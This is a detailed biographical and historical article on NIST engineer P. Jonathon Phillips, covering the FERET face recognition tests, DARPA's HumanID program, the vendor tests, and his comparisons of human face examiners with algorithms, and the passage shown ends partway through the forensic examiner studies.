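# P. Jonathon Phillips: from face recognition tests and DARPA HumanID to explainable AI at NIST

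## Education, Army research and the FERET face recognition tests

P. Jonathon Phillips is an American electronic engineer at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. From 1994 he organised many of the government's face recognition tests. From 2000 to 2004 he managed a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) program on recognising people at a distance. Later he compared the accuracy of algorithms with that of trained human examiners, and he was first author of NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

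Phillips's influence comes more from how he evaluated other people's recognition methods than from any method of his own. The citation for AFCEA's *Career Achievement Award*, a prize from a US association for defence communications and electronics, credits his work for the field's reliance on competitions and independent evaluations (tests run by a body other than the developer). Award citations tend to flatter, but other researchers have also cited his work often. According to the University of Sassari's *Dr. Jonathon Phillips*, a short biography, an analysis of a decade of face recognition research ranked him second by total citations and first by citations per paper.

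A few terms recur throughout his work. A biometric is a measurable trait, such as a face, an iris or a way of walking, used to recognise a person. Identification means finding out who an unknown person is, and verification means checking whether a person is who they claim to be. The gallery is the set of known people, and a probe is the image or video to match against it. The system computes a similarity score for each pair of images, and scores that meet a threshold count as matches. The false accept rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls a match, and the false reject rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly calls a non-match. A stricter threshold lowers the false accept rate but raises the false reject rate, so both are needed to judge a system.

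Phillips earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in electronic and computer engineering at George Mason University in Virginia, then a doctorate in operations research, the mathematics of optimisation and decision-making, at Rutgers University. His author biography in Sarkar, Phillips and colleagues, *The HumanID Gait Challenge Problem*, lists these degrees. He then worked for the US Army at its Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate and at the Army Research Laboratory in Adelphi, Maryland. AFCEA dates his start in face recognition to 1993, but Phillips himself gave 1992 in *Who is It?*, a November 2002 news article in Route Fifty.

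### Matching pursuit filters

While working for the Army, Phillips developed his own recognition algorithm. He demonstrated it on 172 people in *Matching pursuit filters applied to face identification* (Phillips, 1994). The algorithm used only the regions around the nose and eyes, which change less than the rest of the head when someone smiles or gets a haircut. A longer Army report under the same title (Phillips, 1998) described the method in full and added the interior of the face at reduced scale.

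The method is an adapted wavelet expansion. A wavelet is a small ripple-like pattern that occupies one spot in an image and responds to detail of a certain size and direction. An expansion approximates an image $t$ as a weighted sum of such patterns, $t \approx a_0g_0 + a_1g_1 + \dots$, so the weights can represent the image. Matching pursuit, an earlier technique by Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang, picks the patterns one at a time. It takes the wavelet that best fits the signal, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. Each pick makes the reconstruction slightly more accurate.

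Phillips kept the one-at-a-time selection but dropped fidelity as the goal. To find a nose in a picture, his program chose wavelets whose weights were nearly the same for every nose in the training set. To tell people apart, it chose wavelets whose weights differed as much as possible between people. It then measured the similarity of two faces by the angle between their lists of weights, added the scores for five facial regions, and picked the gallery member with the highest total.

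Phillips contrasted his filters with principal component analysis, a popular method that compresses faces into a small number of standard components. With one picture per person, that method works only to the extent that the features that compress faces well also distinguish them. Phillips designed his filters to find the distinguishing features directly. He tested them on a gallery of 311 people and another of 2,175 police mugshots, both with one picture per person, when most published work used fewer than 50 people.

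### The FERET database and the first two tests

The Face Recognition Technology program, or FERET, was meant to fix the problem of those small galleries. Phillips, Moon and colleagues (1998) write in *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* that many papers reported more than 95% correct recognition, usually on fewer than 50 people. Few researchers used a common set of images, and fewer still kept separate images for training and testing. If two laboratories both reported 95%, nobody could tell which had the better algorithm, or whether either would work on a thousand new people.

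FERET began in September 1993. Phillips ran it as technical agent for its sponsor, the Defense Department's Counterdrug Technology Development Program. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, FERET cost more than $6.5 million in total. Part of the money paid for algorithms. From 24 proposals, the government picked five teams, including groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Southern California (USC).

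The intended uses shaped the tests. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) describes two. In the first, an electronic mug book, an officer submits a surveillance photograph, the system displays the 20 most similar faces, and the officer makes the final decision. In the second, a camera at an airport or doorway is used to find a few suspects among a great many people who are not in the gallery.

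Harry Wechsler of George Mason University directed the photography in collaboration with Phillips. Over 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, his team collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Each sitting produced 5 to 11 pictures. Two were taken from the front, with different expressions, and the rest at angles out to full profile. For 200 sets, the photographers took a third frontal picture with a different camera and different lighting. They also photographed some people again, in some cases more than two years later, and these repeat sittings, or duplicates, were the most informative part of the collection.

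The program released 503 of the 1,564 sets to researchers for development. The government sequestered the remaining images so that nobody could tune an algorithm to them. The tests drew on both portions, but developers could not have prepared for most of the faces.

For the first test, in August 1994, government staff carried the images to each laboratory on data tapes. They replaced the file names with random numbers, stayed while the algorithm ran, removed the images afterwards and took the output away for scoring. The main part used a gallery of 317 people. A second part modelled the airport, with 25 people in the gallery and 204 probe images of people outside it, and counted false alarms. A third measured the effect of turned heads. The organisers mistakenly included 180 images in the main gallery in which the face was smaller than specified. They excluded these from the scores, and found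 that the MIT and USC algorithms did 8 to 9 percent worse when the images were included.

The results persuaded the organisers to focus on larger galleries and duplicates, and to leave turned heads for later. In March 1995 the gallery grew to 831 people and the number of duplicate probes rose from 60 to 463. The MIT and USC algorithms scored almost identically on frontal pictures taken the same day, but both did markedly worse when the two pictures came from different dates. The MIT team also reran its algorithm on galleries of increasing size, and its performance on duplicates fell by more than 10 percent between 100 people and 831, so results on 50 faces had been a poor guide to results on 1,000.

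### The design of the September 1996 test

For the third test Phillips and his colleagues rewrote the protocol. Each algorithm received a target set of 3,323 images, to treat as known, and a query set of 3,816 images, to treat as unknown. It had to report a similarity score for every pair, more than 12.6 million in all. Phillips and colleagues state three design principles:

1. The algorithm must treat every target image as a different person, even where two images show the same one. Random labels enforced this.
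2. All training must end before the test starts, so that an algorithm carries a general representation of faces and not one fitted to a particular gallery.
3. The algorithm must compute a similarity score between every query image and every target image.

Together these rules let scorers use what the designers called virtual galleries. Once they have the full table of similarities, they can pick any subset of the target images as a gallery and any subset of the query images as probes, and calculate how the algorithm would have done on that test without running it again. They can compare a gallery of 100 people with one of 1,000, or build several galleries of equal size from different people and see how much the score changes. But the second principle ruled out the straightforward form of Fisher discriminant analysis, a statistical method fitted to the people in a given gallery, so the University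 of Maryland team had to adapt the method to enter the test.

The identification score at rank $k$ is the fraction of probes whose correct match is among the top $k$ candidates. It equals $R_k/|P|$, where $|P|$ is the number of probes and $R_k$ is the number whose correct match ranks $k$ or better. In the designers' example, the correct person is among the top five for 80 of 100 probes, so the score at rank five is 0.8. The measure suits the mug book, where an officer looks through a page of candidates, but not the airport, because it assumes that every probe has a match in the gallery.

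Even with a sound protocol, a test needs images of the right difficulty, a challenge the FERET designers called the "three bears problem", after the Goldilocks story. If a test is too easy, developers just tune the algorithms they already have. If it is too hard, every algorithm fails and the scores can't be used to tell which is closer to a solution. *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues, 1998) describes how the difficulty was kept in range. In 1993 most algorithms handled fewer than 50 faces, often rigidly aligned in the frame, so the first collection aimed for about 300 people without alignment. Later sessions added more people and longer gaps between images as the algorithms improved.

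### Results in 1996 and 1997

The third test ran in September 1996 and again in March 1997, and the published results cover 12 algorithms. Ten received the positions of the eyes; the other two, from MIT and USC, had to find the face unaided. Phillips's team entered two standard methods, principal component analysis and simple correlation, as baselines, but his matching pursuit filters were not among the 12.

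Phillips and colleagues measure progress by how well the best fully automatic algorithm at each date performed on the easiest kind of probe, a second frontal picture taken at the same sitting.

| Test | People in gallery | Duplicate probes | Best score at rank one, same sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 317 | 60 | 78% |
| March 1995 | 831 | 463 | 93% |
| September 1996 | 1,196 | 722 | 87% |
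| March 1997 (same test) | 1,196 | 722 | 95% |

Scores did not rise as steadily with the size of the database as the designers' summary suggests. The best result in September 1996, on a larger gallery, was below the best from March 1995, which was not exceeded until the March 1997 round.

Duplicates were much harder. MIT's score on them rose from 39% in March 1995 to 51% in September 1996, while USC's stayed at 57 to 58%, although the later test used a larger gallery and probes that the designers considered more difficult. The 234 probes taken at least a year after the gallery picture were the hardest. The problem continued after FERET. In 2002 Phillips told Route Fifty that two years earlier the best systems had reached about 98% on pictures taken minutes apart and 65% on pictures taken 18 months apart.

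Perhaps the most useful finding was that scores varied widely between virtual galleries. The scorers split the people into six galleries of about 200 and scored the same algorithms on each. The average score ranged from 80% to 94% on same-sitting probes, and from 24% to 69% on duplicates, for which five of the galleries had probes. Elapsed time does not explain the spread, since the gallery with the worst average had a shorter mean gap between pictures (9.9 months) than one that averaged 52% (10.7 months). The ranking of the algorithms also changed. One Maryland entry placed anywhere from third to ninth on duplicates, depending on which 200 people were in the gallery, so a laboratory that tested on a single small set of faces could have reported a misleading rank in good faith.

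The algorithms ranked differently at identification and verification, so the best choice for a buyer depended on the task. MIT's algorithm was clearly the best at identification in September 1996, but no algorithm led on every category of probe in verification. In March 1997, USC's algorithm did better than Maryland's at identification but worse at verification.

Phillips and colleagues also conclude that the tests contributed significantly to progress. That is plausible, since laboratories now had a shared target and a large set of images to practise on. But the rising scores cannot establish it, because computers and methods were improving anyway and there is no comparison showing how the field would have progressed without FERET. The tests also measured only laboratory accuracy, not speed or the other demands of a working system.

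### Criticism of the database and the move to NIST

Later criticism of FERET has focused more on the faces than on the scoring. The artist Trevor Paglen selected ten portraits from the database, ran them through an algorithm that marks the corners of the eyes, nose and lips, and showed the prints as *It Began as a Military Experiment* (2017). CNN covered the work in October 2026, ahead of a retrospective in Cincinnati. *These were the 'Adams and Eves' of facial recognition technology* (Palumbo, 2026) describes a data set of "thousands of government employees" that DARPA used to develop and train the technology. Paglen Studio's *It Began as a Military Experiment* (2017) describes "tens of thousands of pictures of many thousands of people", most of them workers at a military base in Maryland.

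Both descriptions overstate the size of the database, which held 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people. The Maryland base is also doubtful, because Phillips and colleagues wrote in the 1996 Army report that most of the early sessions took place at George Mason University and several at Army laboratory sites. CNN is partly right about the sponsor, since the money came from the counterdrug program and passed through DARPA, which is named as sponsor on that report's cover.

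The 1996 report records that an assistant briefed each FERET volunteer and obtained a written release, which US privacy law required, and that each file name included a code for whether the image could appear in print. At first the program gave the images only to researchers in the United States, because of legal questions about people's rights to their own faces. Carnegie Museums' *How Machines See Us—and Why*, an article on an exhibition that included the portraits, warns about images "captured without our consent", but this would be wrong as a description of FERET.

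Even where volunteers gave signed consent in 1994, there is room for unease about how their pictures were later used. The development images went to more than 100 groups outside the program, and NIST describes many of the FERET algorithms as the foundation of later commercial systems. NIST still distributes the pictures, according to the Department of Commerce's *Color FERET Database*, a catalogue entry updated in June 2026. People who volunteered for research in the early 1990s could hardly have foreseen these uses, or the display of their pictures in a gallery.

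The tests had another weakness, which Paglen's work does not address. In the 1996 report, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that people had raised questions about the mix of ages, races and sexes in the database. They set these questions aside because, they said, the key issue at that stage was performance on a large number of individuals. The tests accordingly broke scores down by expression, lighting, pose, image size and date, but never by age, race or sex, so the published results would not have shown whether an algorithm failed more often on women or on Black subjects.

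Phillips moved to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory in 1997, when the last FERET results were still unpublished. The counterdrug office closed the program in 1998, and the database also moved to NIST.

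## DARPA's Human Identification at a Distance program, 2000 to 2004

FERET tested algorithms mostly on posed portraits. DARPA's Human Identification at a Distance program, or HumanID, aimed to recognise people who were far from the camera and making no effort to be recognised. Its main purpose was to protect military bases and other facilities by warning guards early of a possible attacker.

David Gunning, a DARPA program manager, presented the idea in September 1999 to the Biometric Consortium, a network of government agencies, vendors and academics. Daukantas reported in *Agency aims to ID from afar* that DARPA had just approved the study and that Gunning proposed working in stages. The system would first pick out a distant figure by build and gait. Face recognition and thermography, which measures the heat given off by blood vessels in the head, would add evidence at middle range. Closer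 up, the system might use the iris, the voice or even body odour. It could also catalogue repeat visitors, whom guards reviewing hours of video tend to miss.

By 2003 the goal had become ambitious. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes a system that would recognise uncooperative people at any hour and in any weather, alone or in groups and possibly in disguise. It would recognise them as unique individuals, but "not necessarily by name". For example, it could detect, without having his name, that the same man had walked past a gate three days in a row.

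Phillips managed the program while on detail (temporary assignment) from NIST, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA's goal is 'total information awareness'* (2002). DARPA program managers contract research out to universities, companies and government laboratories, so other people invented most of HumanID's devices. Phillips's influence is easier to see in the program's data collection and testing. *Human identification technical challenges* (Phillips, 2002) covers both alongside the recognition techniques, reporting that the program was building a large database of imagery and investigating statistical methods for assessing performance.

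### Technologies and budget

Most face recognition systems of the time worked best indoors, on cooperative people within 10 feet of the camera. HumanID's contractors built a system that detected people and faces at 20 to 150 feet and then zoomed in to recognise them. The program ran an operational evaluation of the system at 25 to 150 feet in fiscal 2002, according to a program summary on *Human ID at a Distance (HumanID)*, a web page from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

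Contractors also built a face recognition system that combined infrared and visible light, and a low-power radar that detected people across a wide area and then classified their gait in a narrow beam. DARPA lists several more experimental sensors, including one that could read a cooperative person's iris from up to 10 metres away and a radar meant to pick out an individual in a crowd of fewer than 100. The program's three-dimensional work used morphable models, which are computer models of the head that estimate how a person would look from the front, given a photograph from any angle.

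DARPA planned to combine these strands in the program's last two years. In fiscal 2003 researchers were to develop algorithms for locating people up to 150 metres (about 500 feet) away. In fiscal 2004 they were to demonstrate a system that identified people at that range in visible light, and to combine face and gait recognition in a system that worked day and night. DARPA was also planning a demonstration with the Office of Naval Research on protecting ships in port, and was particularly interested in the naval facility in Bahrain.

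Two official sources give slightly different budget figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a March 2003 briefing for Congress, drew on the previous year's budget documents. DARPA's own report followed in May 2003.

| Fiscal year | Congressional Research Service | DARPA |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $11.8 million | not listed |
| 2002 | $15.9 million | $16.7 million |
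| 2003 | $14.5 million (request) | $11.1 million |
| 2004 | not listed | $4.3 million (request) |

Funding for the four years comes to about $44 million, using DARPA's figures where they exist. DARPA requested no money for 2005 because it planned to finish the program in 2004.

### The gait challenge

Gait was the least proven of HumanID's main biometrics. Most earlier studies had used fewer than 30 people, filmed indoors or under few conditions, and some algorithms had achieved perfect scores. Phillips, Sudeep Sarkar of the University of South Florida and their colleagues responded with a challenge problem, which let researchers score their own methods using a public package of data, experiments and a baseline algorithm. Like FERET, it had a gallery and probe sets, but they contained video instead of photographs.

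Sarkar and colleagues filmed 122 volunteers outdoors in May and November 2001, producing 1,870 sequences. Each person walked around two oval courses, one on grass and one on concrete, in view of two cameras about 30 degrees apart. The team varied five conditions: the surface, the camera angle, the shoes, whether the walker carried a 6-kilogram briefcase, and the date. These conditions allowed up to 32 combinations per person, but only 33 people came to both sessions.

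The gallery showed people walking on grass in one pair of shoes, without a briefcase, filmed by the right-hand camera. Each of the 12 experiments matched a different set of probes against this gallery, changing one or more conditions.

The baseline algorithm works in four steps:

1. A person draws a box around the walker in the first, middle and last frames, and the program estimates the boxes in between.
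2. The program learns what the background looks like, labels the pixels that differ from it as the walker, and scales the resulting silhouette to a standard height.
3. It counts the silhouette's pixels in the lower half of the frame. The count peaks when the legs are farthest apart and dips when they overlap, which gives the length of a gait cycle (two strides).
4. It compares the silhouettes in the probe with those in the gallery over time.

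For two silhouettes $A$ and $B$, the similarity is the number of pixels they share divided by the number that either one covers:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The similarity between two frames ranges from 0 for silhouettes with no overlap to 1 for identical silhouettes. The algorithm cuts the probe into gait cycles, slides each cycle along the gallery sequence and adds up the frame similarities at each position. It keeps the highest total for each cycle and uses the median of these totals as the final score. Using the median limits the effect when a shadow or a passer-by spoils the silhouettes in one cycle.

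The baseline identified 78% of probes correctly in the easiest experiment, where only the shoes differed. The rate was 32% when the surface changed from grass to concrete, and 3% after a gap of six months. Carrying a briefcase affected the rate less than one might expect.

Identification rates show the effect of each condition only roughly, because they also depend on how well the wrong people match. The team therefore measured how much each condition changed the similarity scores between two sequences of the same person. The median change was 0.8% for shoes, 1.6% for camera angle, 2.7% for the briefcase, 4.3% for elapsed time and 6.6% for surface. Elapsed time lowered identification rates the most. Surface changed the similarity scores more than time did, but that difference was not statistically significant.

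Surface and time seem to have hurt recognition most because they altered the walk itself. Both changed the length of people's gait cycles more than the other conditions did. But the experiment cannot show how much of the six-month drop came from changes in gait. Volunteers returned in November in different clothes, often different shoes, and under different outdoor light, all of which can change a silhouette. Sarkar and colleagues speculate that a combination of these factors caused the drop. The test would have been cleaner if the volunteers had worn the same outfit both times.

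Spotting a suspect from old footage requires gait to stay recognisable for months and on any surface, and the baseline failed at that. Gait recognition looked more promising for following someone from one camera to the next over a few minutes, a use that Sarkar and colleagues suggest. Even for that use, its performance was uneven, since the baseline identified 56 of the 122 people in fewer than 40% of the experiments they took part in. The team could not see why from these people's videos or silhouettes.

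The designers released a first version of the challenge in 2002, and many algorithms with perfect scores on older data did worse on it than the simple baseline. By the end of 2003, researchers had algorithms that beat the baseline, though matching across surfaces remained hard.

### The Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002

Phillips's largest test in these years was the Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002, which evaluated commercial face recognition systems. NIST says it ran the test in response to the USA PATRIOT Act and a 2002 law on border security. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required NIST to develop and certify accuracy standards for biometrics in visa control. HumanID was one of the test's sponsors, and Phillips organised it with colleagues from NIST, the counterdrug program and a Navy engineering centre.

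Ten companies brought their systems to a naval base in Dahlgren, Virginia, in July and August 2002. The main test, described in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003), used 121,589 images of 37,437 people, about 30 times as many people as in FERET. Comparing every image with every other took about 15 billion comparisons. The images came from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications. The organisers encoded the names, but these people had sat for visa photographs, not for research as FERET's subjects had.

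The best systems verified 90% of people correctly at a false accept rate of 1%, against 80% in a comparable test in 2000. That halved the error rate. The other results showed where the technology still fell short:

- Outdoors, the best system verified only about half of people at the same false accept rate, even when the indoor picture was from the same day.
- The best system identified 85% of people from a database of 800, but 73% from the full 37,437. Each doubling of the database cost two to three percentage points.
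- Identification fell by about five points for each year between the two pictures.
- Morphable models helped greatly with turned heads. They raised one system's identification rate from 26% to 84%, though on a database of only 87 people.
- Video gave no better recognition than still pictures.

The test also measured how well systems could decide whether a passer-by was on a watch list and, if so, identify the person. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best system detected and identified 77% of listed people when the list held 25 names, and 56% when it held 3,000. At a checkpoint passed each day by 10,000 people who are not on the list, that rate would mean about 100 false alarms a day.

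Phillips and colleagues also broke the scores down by sex and age, though not by race. The FERET tests had not included such a breakdown. Systems generally recognised men more easily than women, and older people more easily than younger ones. The leading systems averaged 62% for people aged 18 to 22 and 74% for those aged 38 to 42.

The gait team compared its results with those of the face systems outdoors. At a false accept rate of 1%, the baseline gait algorithm had a median verification rate of 57% on same-day video, against 34% for the median face system on same-day outdoor pictures. The face rate fell to 22% after about five months, and the gait rate fell to 6% after six. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that gait could compete with faces outdoors, but their figures support this only over short periods. The comparison also favoured gait, because the face systems were tested on sequestered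 images, while the gait team tested its own algorithm on its own data, with bounding boxes drawn by hand.

Route Fifty reported in November 2002 that Phillips believed the results showed face recognition was mature enough for real-world use. The indoor scores support that view for checking a traveller against a visa photograph, but the outdoor scores do not support it for the kind of surveillance HumanID was meant for. He also said that the test would not produce a buyer's guide. The published summary says agencies should define their application first and then run further trials of suitable systems.

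The results reached Congress through a report that the two laws required on visa technology. In its appendix, NIST (2002) judged face recognition viable for verification and watch lists but not for large-scale identification. On a database of 10,000 people, matching a single fingerprint identified 90% correctly, and matching a face identified 77%. NIST therefore recommended using at least two fingerprints to identify visa applicants, and both fingerprints and a face image to verify visa holders at the border. It later wrote that its comparison of face and fingerprint verification needed updating, partly because its own fingerprint matcher had proved substantially less accurate than commercial ones.

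### The Information Awareness Office and the end of HumanID

In January 2002 DARPA moved HumanID into a new Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. The office's central project was Total Information Awareness (TIA), a prototype system for finding signs of terrorist plots by searching and linking many sources of data. Critics feared that it would give the government access to vast amounts of information about ordinary people and wrongly mark some of them as terrorists.

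It was unclear how closely HumanID was tied to TIA. HumanID was about two years older than the office, but DARPA's budget documents for 2003 named it among the programs whose technology TIA would integrate, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. In a DARPA speech, Poindexter also presented Phillips's work as part of the office's overall "system plan".

Congress demanded a report on TIA and threatened to cut off the project's funds if it did not receive one. DARPA delivered the report in May 2003 and renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness, saying the old name had wrongly suggested dossiers on US citizens. DARPA said HumanID had no specific technology to pass to TIA at that time, though successful research might later contribute to TIA through networks of sensors. It also said that everyone who gave biometric data had volunteered, that review boards had vetted the collection,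 and that the data was stored under random identifiers not linked to names.

These assurances covered the research volunteers, but the critics were worried about the people a finished system would watch. EFF's *Review of May 20 Report on Total Information Awareness* objects that HumanID and two planned successors would make it easier to monitor political demonstrations, religious assemblies and other gatherings, and could discourage people from attending them. DARPA's report conceded that the tools might raise significant privacy issues in some settings, and that agencies might use them to justify keeping surveillance tapes longer. But it did not count them among the programs of greatest concern, which EFF called "a pretty blatant dodge". EFF had the stronger argument, since DARPA had designed HumanID to identify people without their cooperation and its report did not explain what limits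 would apply.

In September 2003, Congress ordered DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office immediately, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). The report lists the only projects that could continue at the agency. They cover early warning of biological attacks, two wargaming programs, and speech and language technology, but not HumanID.

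HumanID was probably not the main reason for the closure. Senator Ron Wyden, who led the opposition, told Government Executive that the discovery of another of the office's projects, a website for betting on terrorist attacks, had given him an additional incentive to end TIA. HumanID also had little left to do by the time of the closure, as DARPA had scheduled its final evaluation and its experiments in combining biometrics for the last three months of 2003. Its two successors, one for recognising suspicious activity and one for a new generation of face recognition, were also missing from the list, which was a greater loss to this line of research.

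In November 2021 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began a 48-month program with the same aim, called BRIAR. It combines face, gait and body shape to recognise people from drones, watchtowers and distances of 300 metres or more. IARPA's fact sheet *BRIAR* (June 2025) names Michigan State University and the company Systems & Technology Research as the lead contractors and NIST as a testing partner.

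## Measuring algorithms against people at NIST

Phillips's assignment to DARPA ended in 2004, and he went back to testing face recognition at NIST. That year, according to AFCEA, he also formed a team from several disciplines to test people and algorithms on the same faces. Police officers, border guards and forensic laboratories already compared faces by eye, so an agency choosing an algorithm needed to know whether the algorithm made fewer mistakes than its own staff.

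### The Grand Challenge and the 2006 evaluations

The Face Recognition Grand Challenge was a development project that ran from May 2004 to March 2006. NIST wanted it to produce algorithms ten times as accurate as those in the Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the leading systems of 2002 had a false reject rate of 20%, so the target was 2%. The Face Recognition Vendor Test 2006 then used sequestered images to check whether developers had reached that target.

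In an important change to the procedure, developers now sent their programs to NIST, which ran them on its own servers with no internet connection (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2009, *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*).

Kevin Bowyer and Patrick Flynn mainly contributed data. Their university, Notre Dame, collected high-resolution portraits, three-dimensional face scans and iris images from the same pool of volunteers. They also studied with Phillips whether algorithms could tell identical twins apart, using pictures of 126 pairs, according to NIST's *Search Publications by*, an index of his papers.

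Four algorithms met the target on the Notre Dame portraits, which had controlled lighting, and the best had a false reject rate of about 1%. When the second picture had uncontrolled lighting, the best rate was 11%, down from 24%, the best result developers had reported on a similar Grand Challenge experiment in January 2005.

The Iris Challenge Evaluations of 2005 and 2006 did the same for iris recognition, which more groups had taken up as a key patent expired. The 2006 test used 59,558 images of 240 people, and the three leading algorithms had median false reject rates of 1.2% to 2.1%. In the 2005 test, which used 2,953 images, the top algorithms had recognised right eyes better than left ones, but the larger 2006 test did not confirm the difference.

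Phillips and his colleagues compared face and iris recognition directly, using images of the same people, and found similar accuracy. The comparison probably favoured faces, because the portraits followed recommended practice for mugshots, while the iris set deliberately included images that had failed the camera's quality check, up to two thirds of the total.

### How fast error rates fell

Phillips (2007), in *Survey of Automatic Face Recognition*, a conference talk, summed up the progress since FERET began. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the false reject rate fell from 79% in 1993 to 1% in 2006. The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

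$$\log_2\frac{79}{1}\approx 6.3 \qquad\qquad \frac{13\ \text{years}}{6.3}\approx 2.1\ \text{years per halving}$$

His NIST staff profile, *P. Jonathon Phillips (Fed)*, extends the two-year rate to 2023 and compares it to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

The 1993 and 2006 figures are hard to compare because they come from different pictures. Phillips and colleagues ran one baseline algorithm, a version of principal component analysis, on every set of images. Its error rate on each set shows roughly how hard that set was.

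| Year | Images | Leading algorithm, false rejects | Baseline algorithm, false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | FERET, taken on different days | 79% | 87% |
| 2002 | State Department visa photographs | 20% | 80% |
| 2006 | State Department visa photographs | 2.6% | 80% |
| 2006 | Notre Dame portraits | 1% | 39% |

The baseline failed half as often on the Notre Dame portraits as on the visa photographs, which is unsurprising because the portraits had about 400 pixels between the eyes and the visa photographs had 75. Only the two visa rows are directly comparable. They show a 7.7-fold improvement between 2002 and 2006, which Phillips and colleagues attribute to algorithm design alone. The rest of the twentyfold gain came from sharper, more evenly lit pictures and from algorithms that could take advantage of them. The 7.7-fold figure comes from the winning algorithm, which Toshiba had designed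 for small images such as passport photographs. The next four algorithms had error rates near 5%, a fourfold improvement on 2002.

Progress was also less steady than the average suggests. Between 1993 and 1997 the error rate on the same FERET images fell by about a third, a pace at which it would halve only every seven years. On the visa photographs it halved about every 16 months. The two-year rule is a fair description of the long trend, but it does not measure a single quantity. Extended to 2023, it implies 15 halvings, or a reduction by a factor of about 33,000, and no single set of images could measure both ends of that range. The false accept rate has also changed. Slides by NIST's Grother chart one developer's false rejects from 2017 to 2026 at one false match in a million, which is a thousand times stricter than the earlier setting.

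Ross Beveridge and several colleagues worked with Phillips on what makes some pictures harder to match than others. They measured the effects of face size, focus, lighting, sex and race on the Notre Dame results. In a 2011 paper with Phillips, they questioned the assumption that quality belongs to a single image, because two good pictures of the same person may still match poorly. That year they released a challenge problem, "The Good, the Bad, & the Ugly", which divided frontal pictures into three sets of increasing difficulty.

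### Students against algorithms

Alice O'Toole, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Dallas, was Phillips's main partner in the work on human accuracy. She brought methods from experimental psychology, including volunteers, timed displays and rating scales. It was difficult to make a human test comparable with an algorithm's because a computer can score millions of face pairs, while a person can score perhaps a hundred.

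The Vendor Test 2006 included a human experiment modeled on a study that O'Toole, Phillips and others published in 2007. Twenty-six undergraduates looked at 80 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person twice. One picture in each pair had controlled lighting and the other did not. Each pair stayed on the screen for two seconds, because earlier work had found that people did no better with unlimited time. The students rated each pair from 1 (sure it was the same person) to 5 (sure it was two different people), and seven algorithms scored the same 80 pairs.

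An algorithm from Tsinghua University did better than the students, and two others did about as well. At a false accept rate of 5%, six of the seven algorithms equalled or beat the students.

This was a striking result for 2006, but the choice of pairs limits what it means. The researchers drew the 80 pairs from about 10 million, taking only those that three to five of eight algorithms had got wrong. They had a good reason, since pairs that all the algorithms get right or all get wrong cannot show which algorithms are better. But the experiment therefore cannot give the average accuracy of people or algorithms on ordinary pairs. The students' five-point scale also allowed only four thresholds, and the strictest gave 5% false accepts. NIST normally scored algorithms at 0.1%, and the experiment could not show how people would do at that rate. The students also did not know the faces, which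 suits a comparison with border checks, but people are far better at recognising faces they know.

Biometric Update's *NIST, University of Texas researchers say there's more to image-based biometric recognition* describes a later experiment on pairs chosen because face recognition systems could not match them. Participants did no better than chance when they saw only the faces. They did better when they could also see the upper body, and just as well when the researchers masked the face but left the body visible. Yet they reported using facial cues, so their accounts were a poor guide to how they had decided.

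### Do algorithms have an other-race effect?

People tend to recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. In 2011 Phillips, O'Toole and three colleagues published a test of whether algorithms show a similar effect. Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues (2023) describe the design in *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification*. Phillips's team combined Vendor Test 2006 systems from France, Germany and the United States into a "Western" algorithm, and those from China, Japan and Korea into an "East Asian" one. Combining several systems reduces the influence of any one developer's quirks.

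The Western algorithm was more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian algorithm on East Asian faces. The obvious explanation is that developers had trained their systems mostly on local faces, but the study could not confirm this because it sorted the algorithms by country of origin, not by training data. It did show that an agency could not assume an accuracy figure from one population would hold for another. NIST credits this line of work with leading to calls for tests of racial bias.

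The team also compared the algorithms with people on a smaller, selected set of faces. People were slightly more accurate with faces of their own race, but their accuracy varied less between races than the algorithms' did. People also beat the algorithms in every condition. Systems from the same 2006 evaluation had matched or beaten students in the lighting experiment, so whether people or algorithms did better depended heavily on which pairs of faces the researchers chose.

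### Forensic examiners and super-recognizers

Students are a reasonable stand-in for the general public, but not for people who give expert opinions to courts. A forensic facial examiner is a trained professional who compares face images, often for use as evidence. A super-recognizer has an unusually high natural ability to recognize faces but no forensic training. A 2009 National Research Council report on forensic science in the United States prompted researchers to measure how accurate such experts are.

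In 2015, Phillips, O'Toole, Carina Hahn and two other colleagues published a first comparison of examiners from the FBI and other police agencies with non-experts and computers. The examiners were far more accurate than both, according to NIST. When the researchers averaged the examiners' scores, to imitate a laboratory that asks several people for an opinion, the group scored 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

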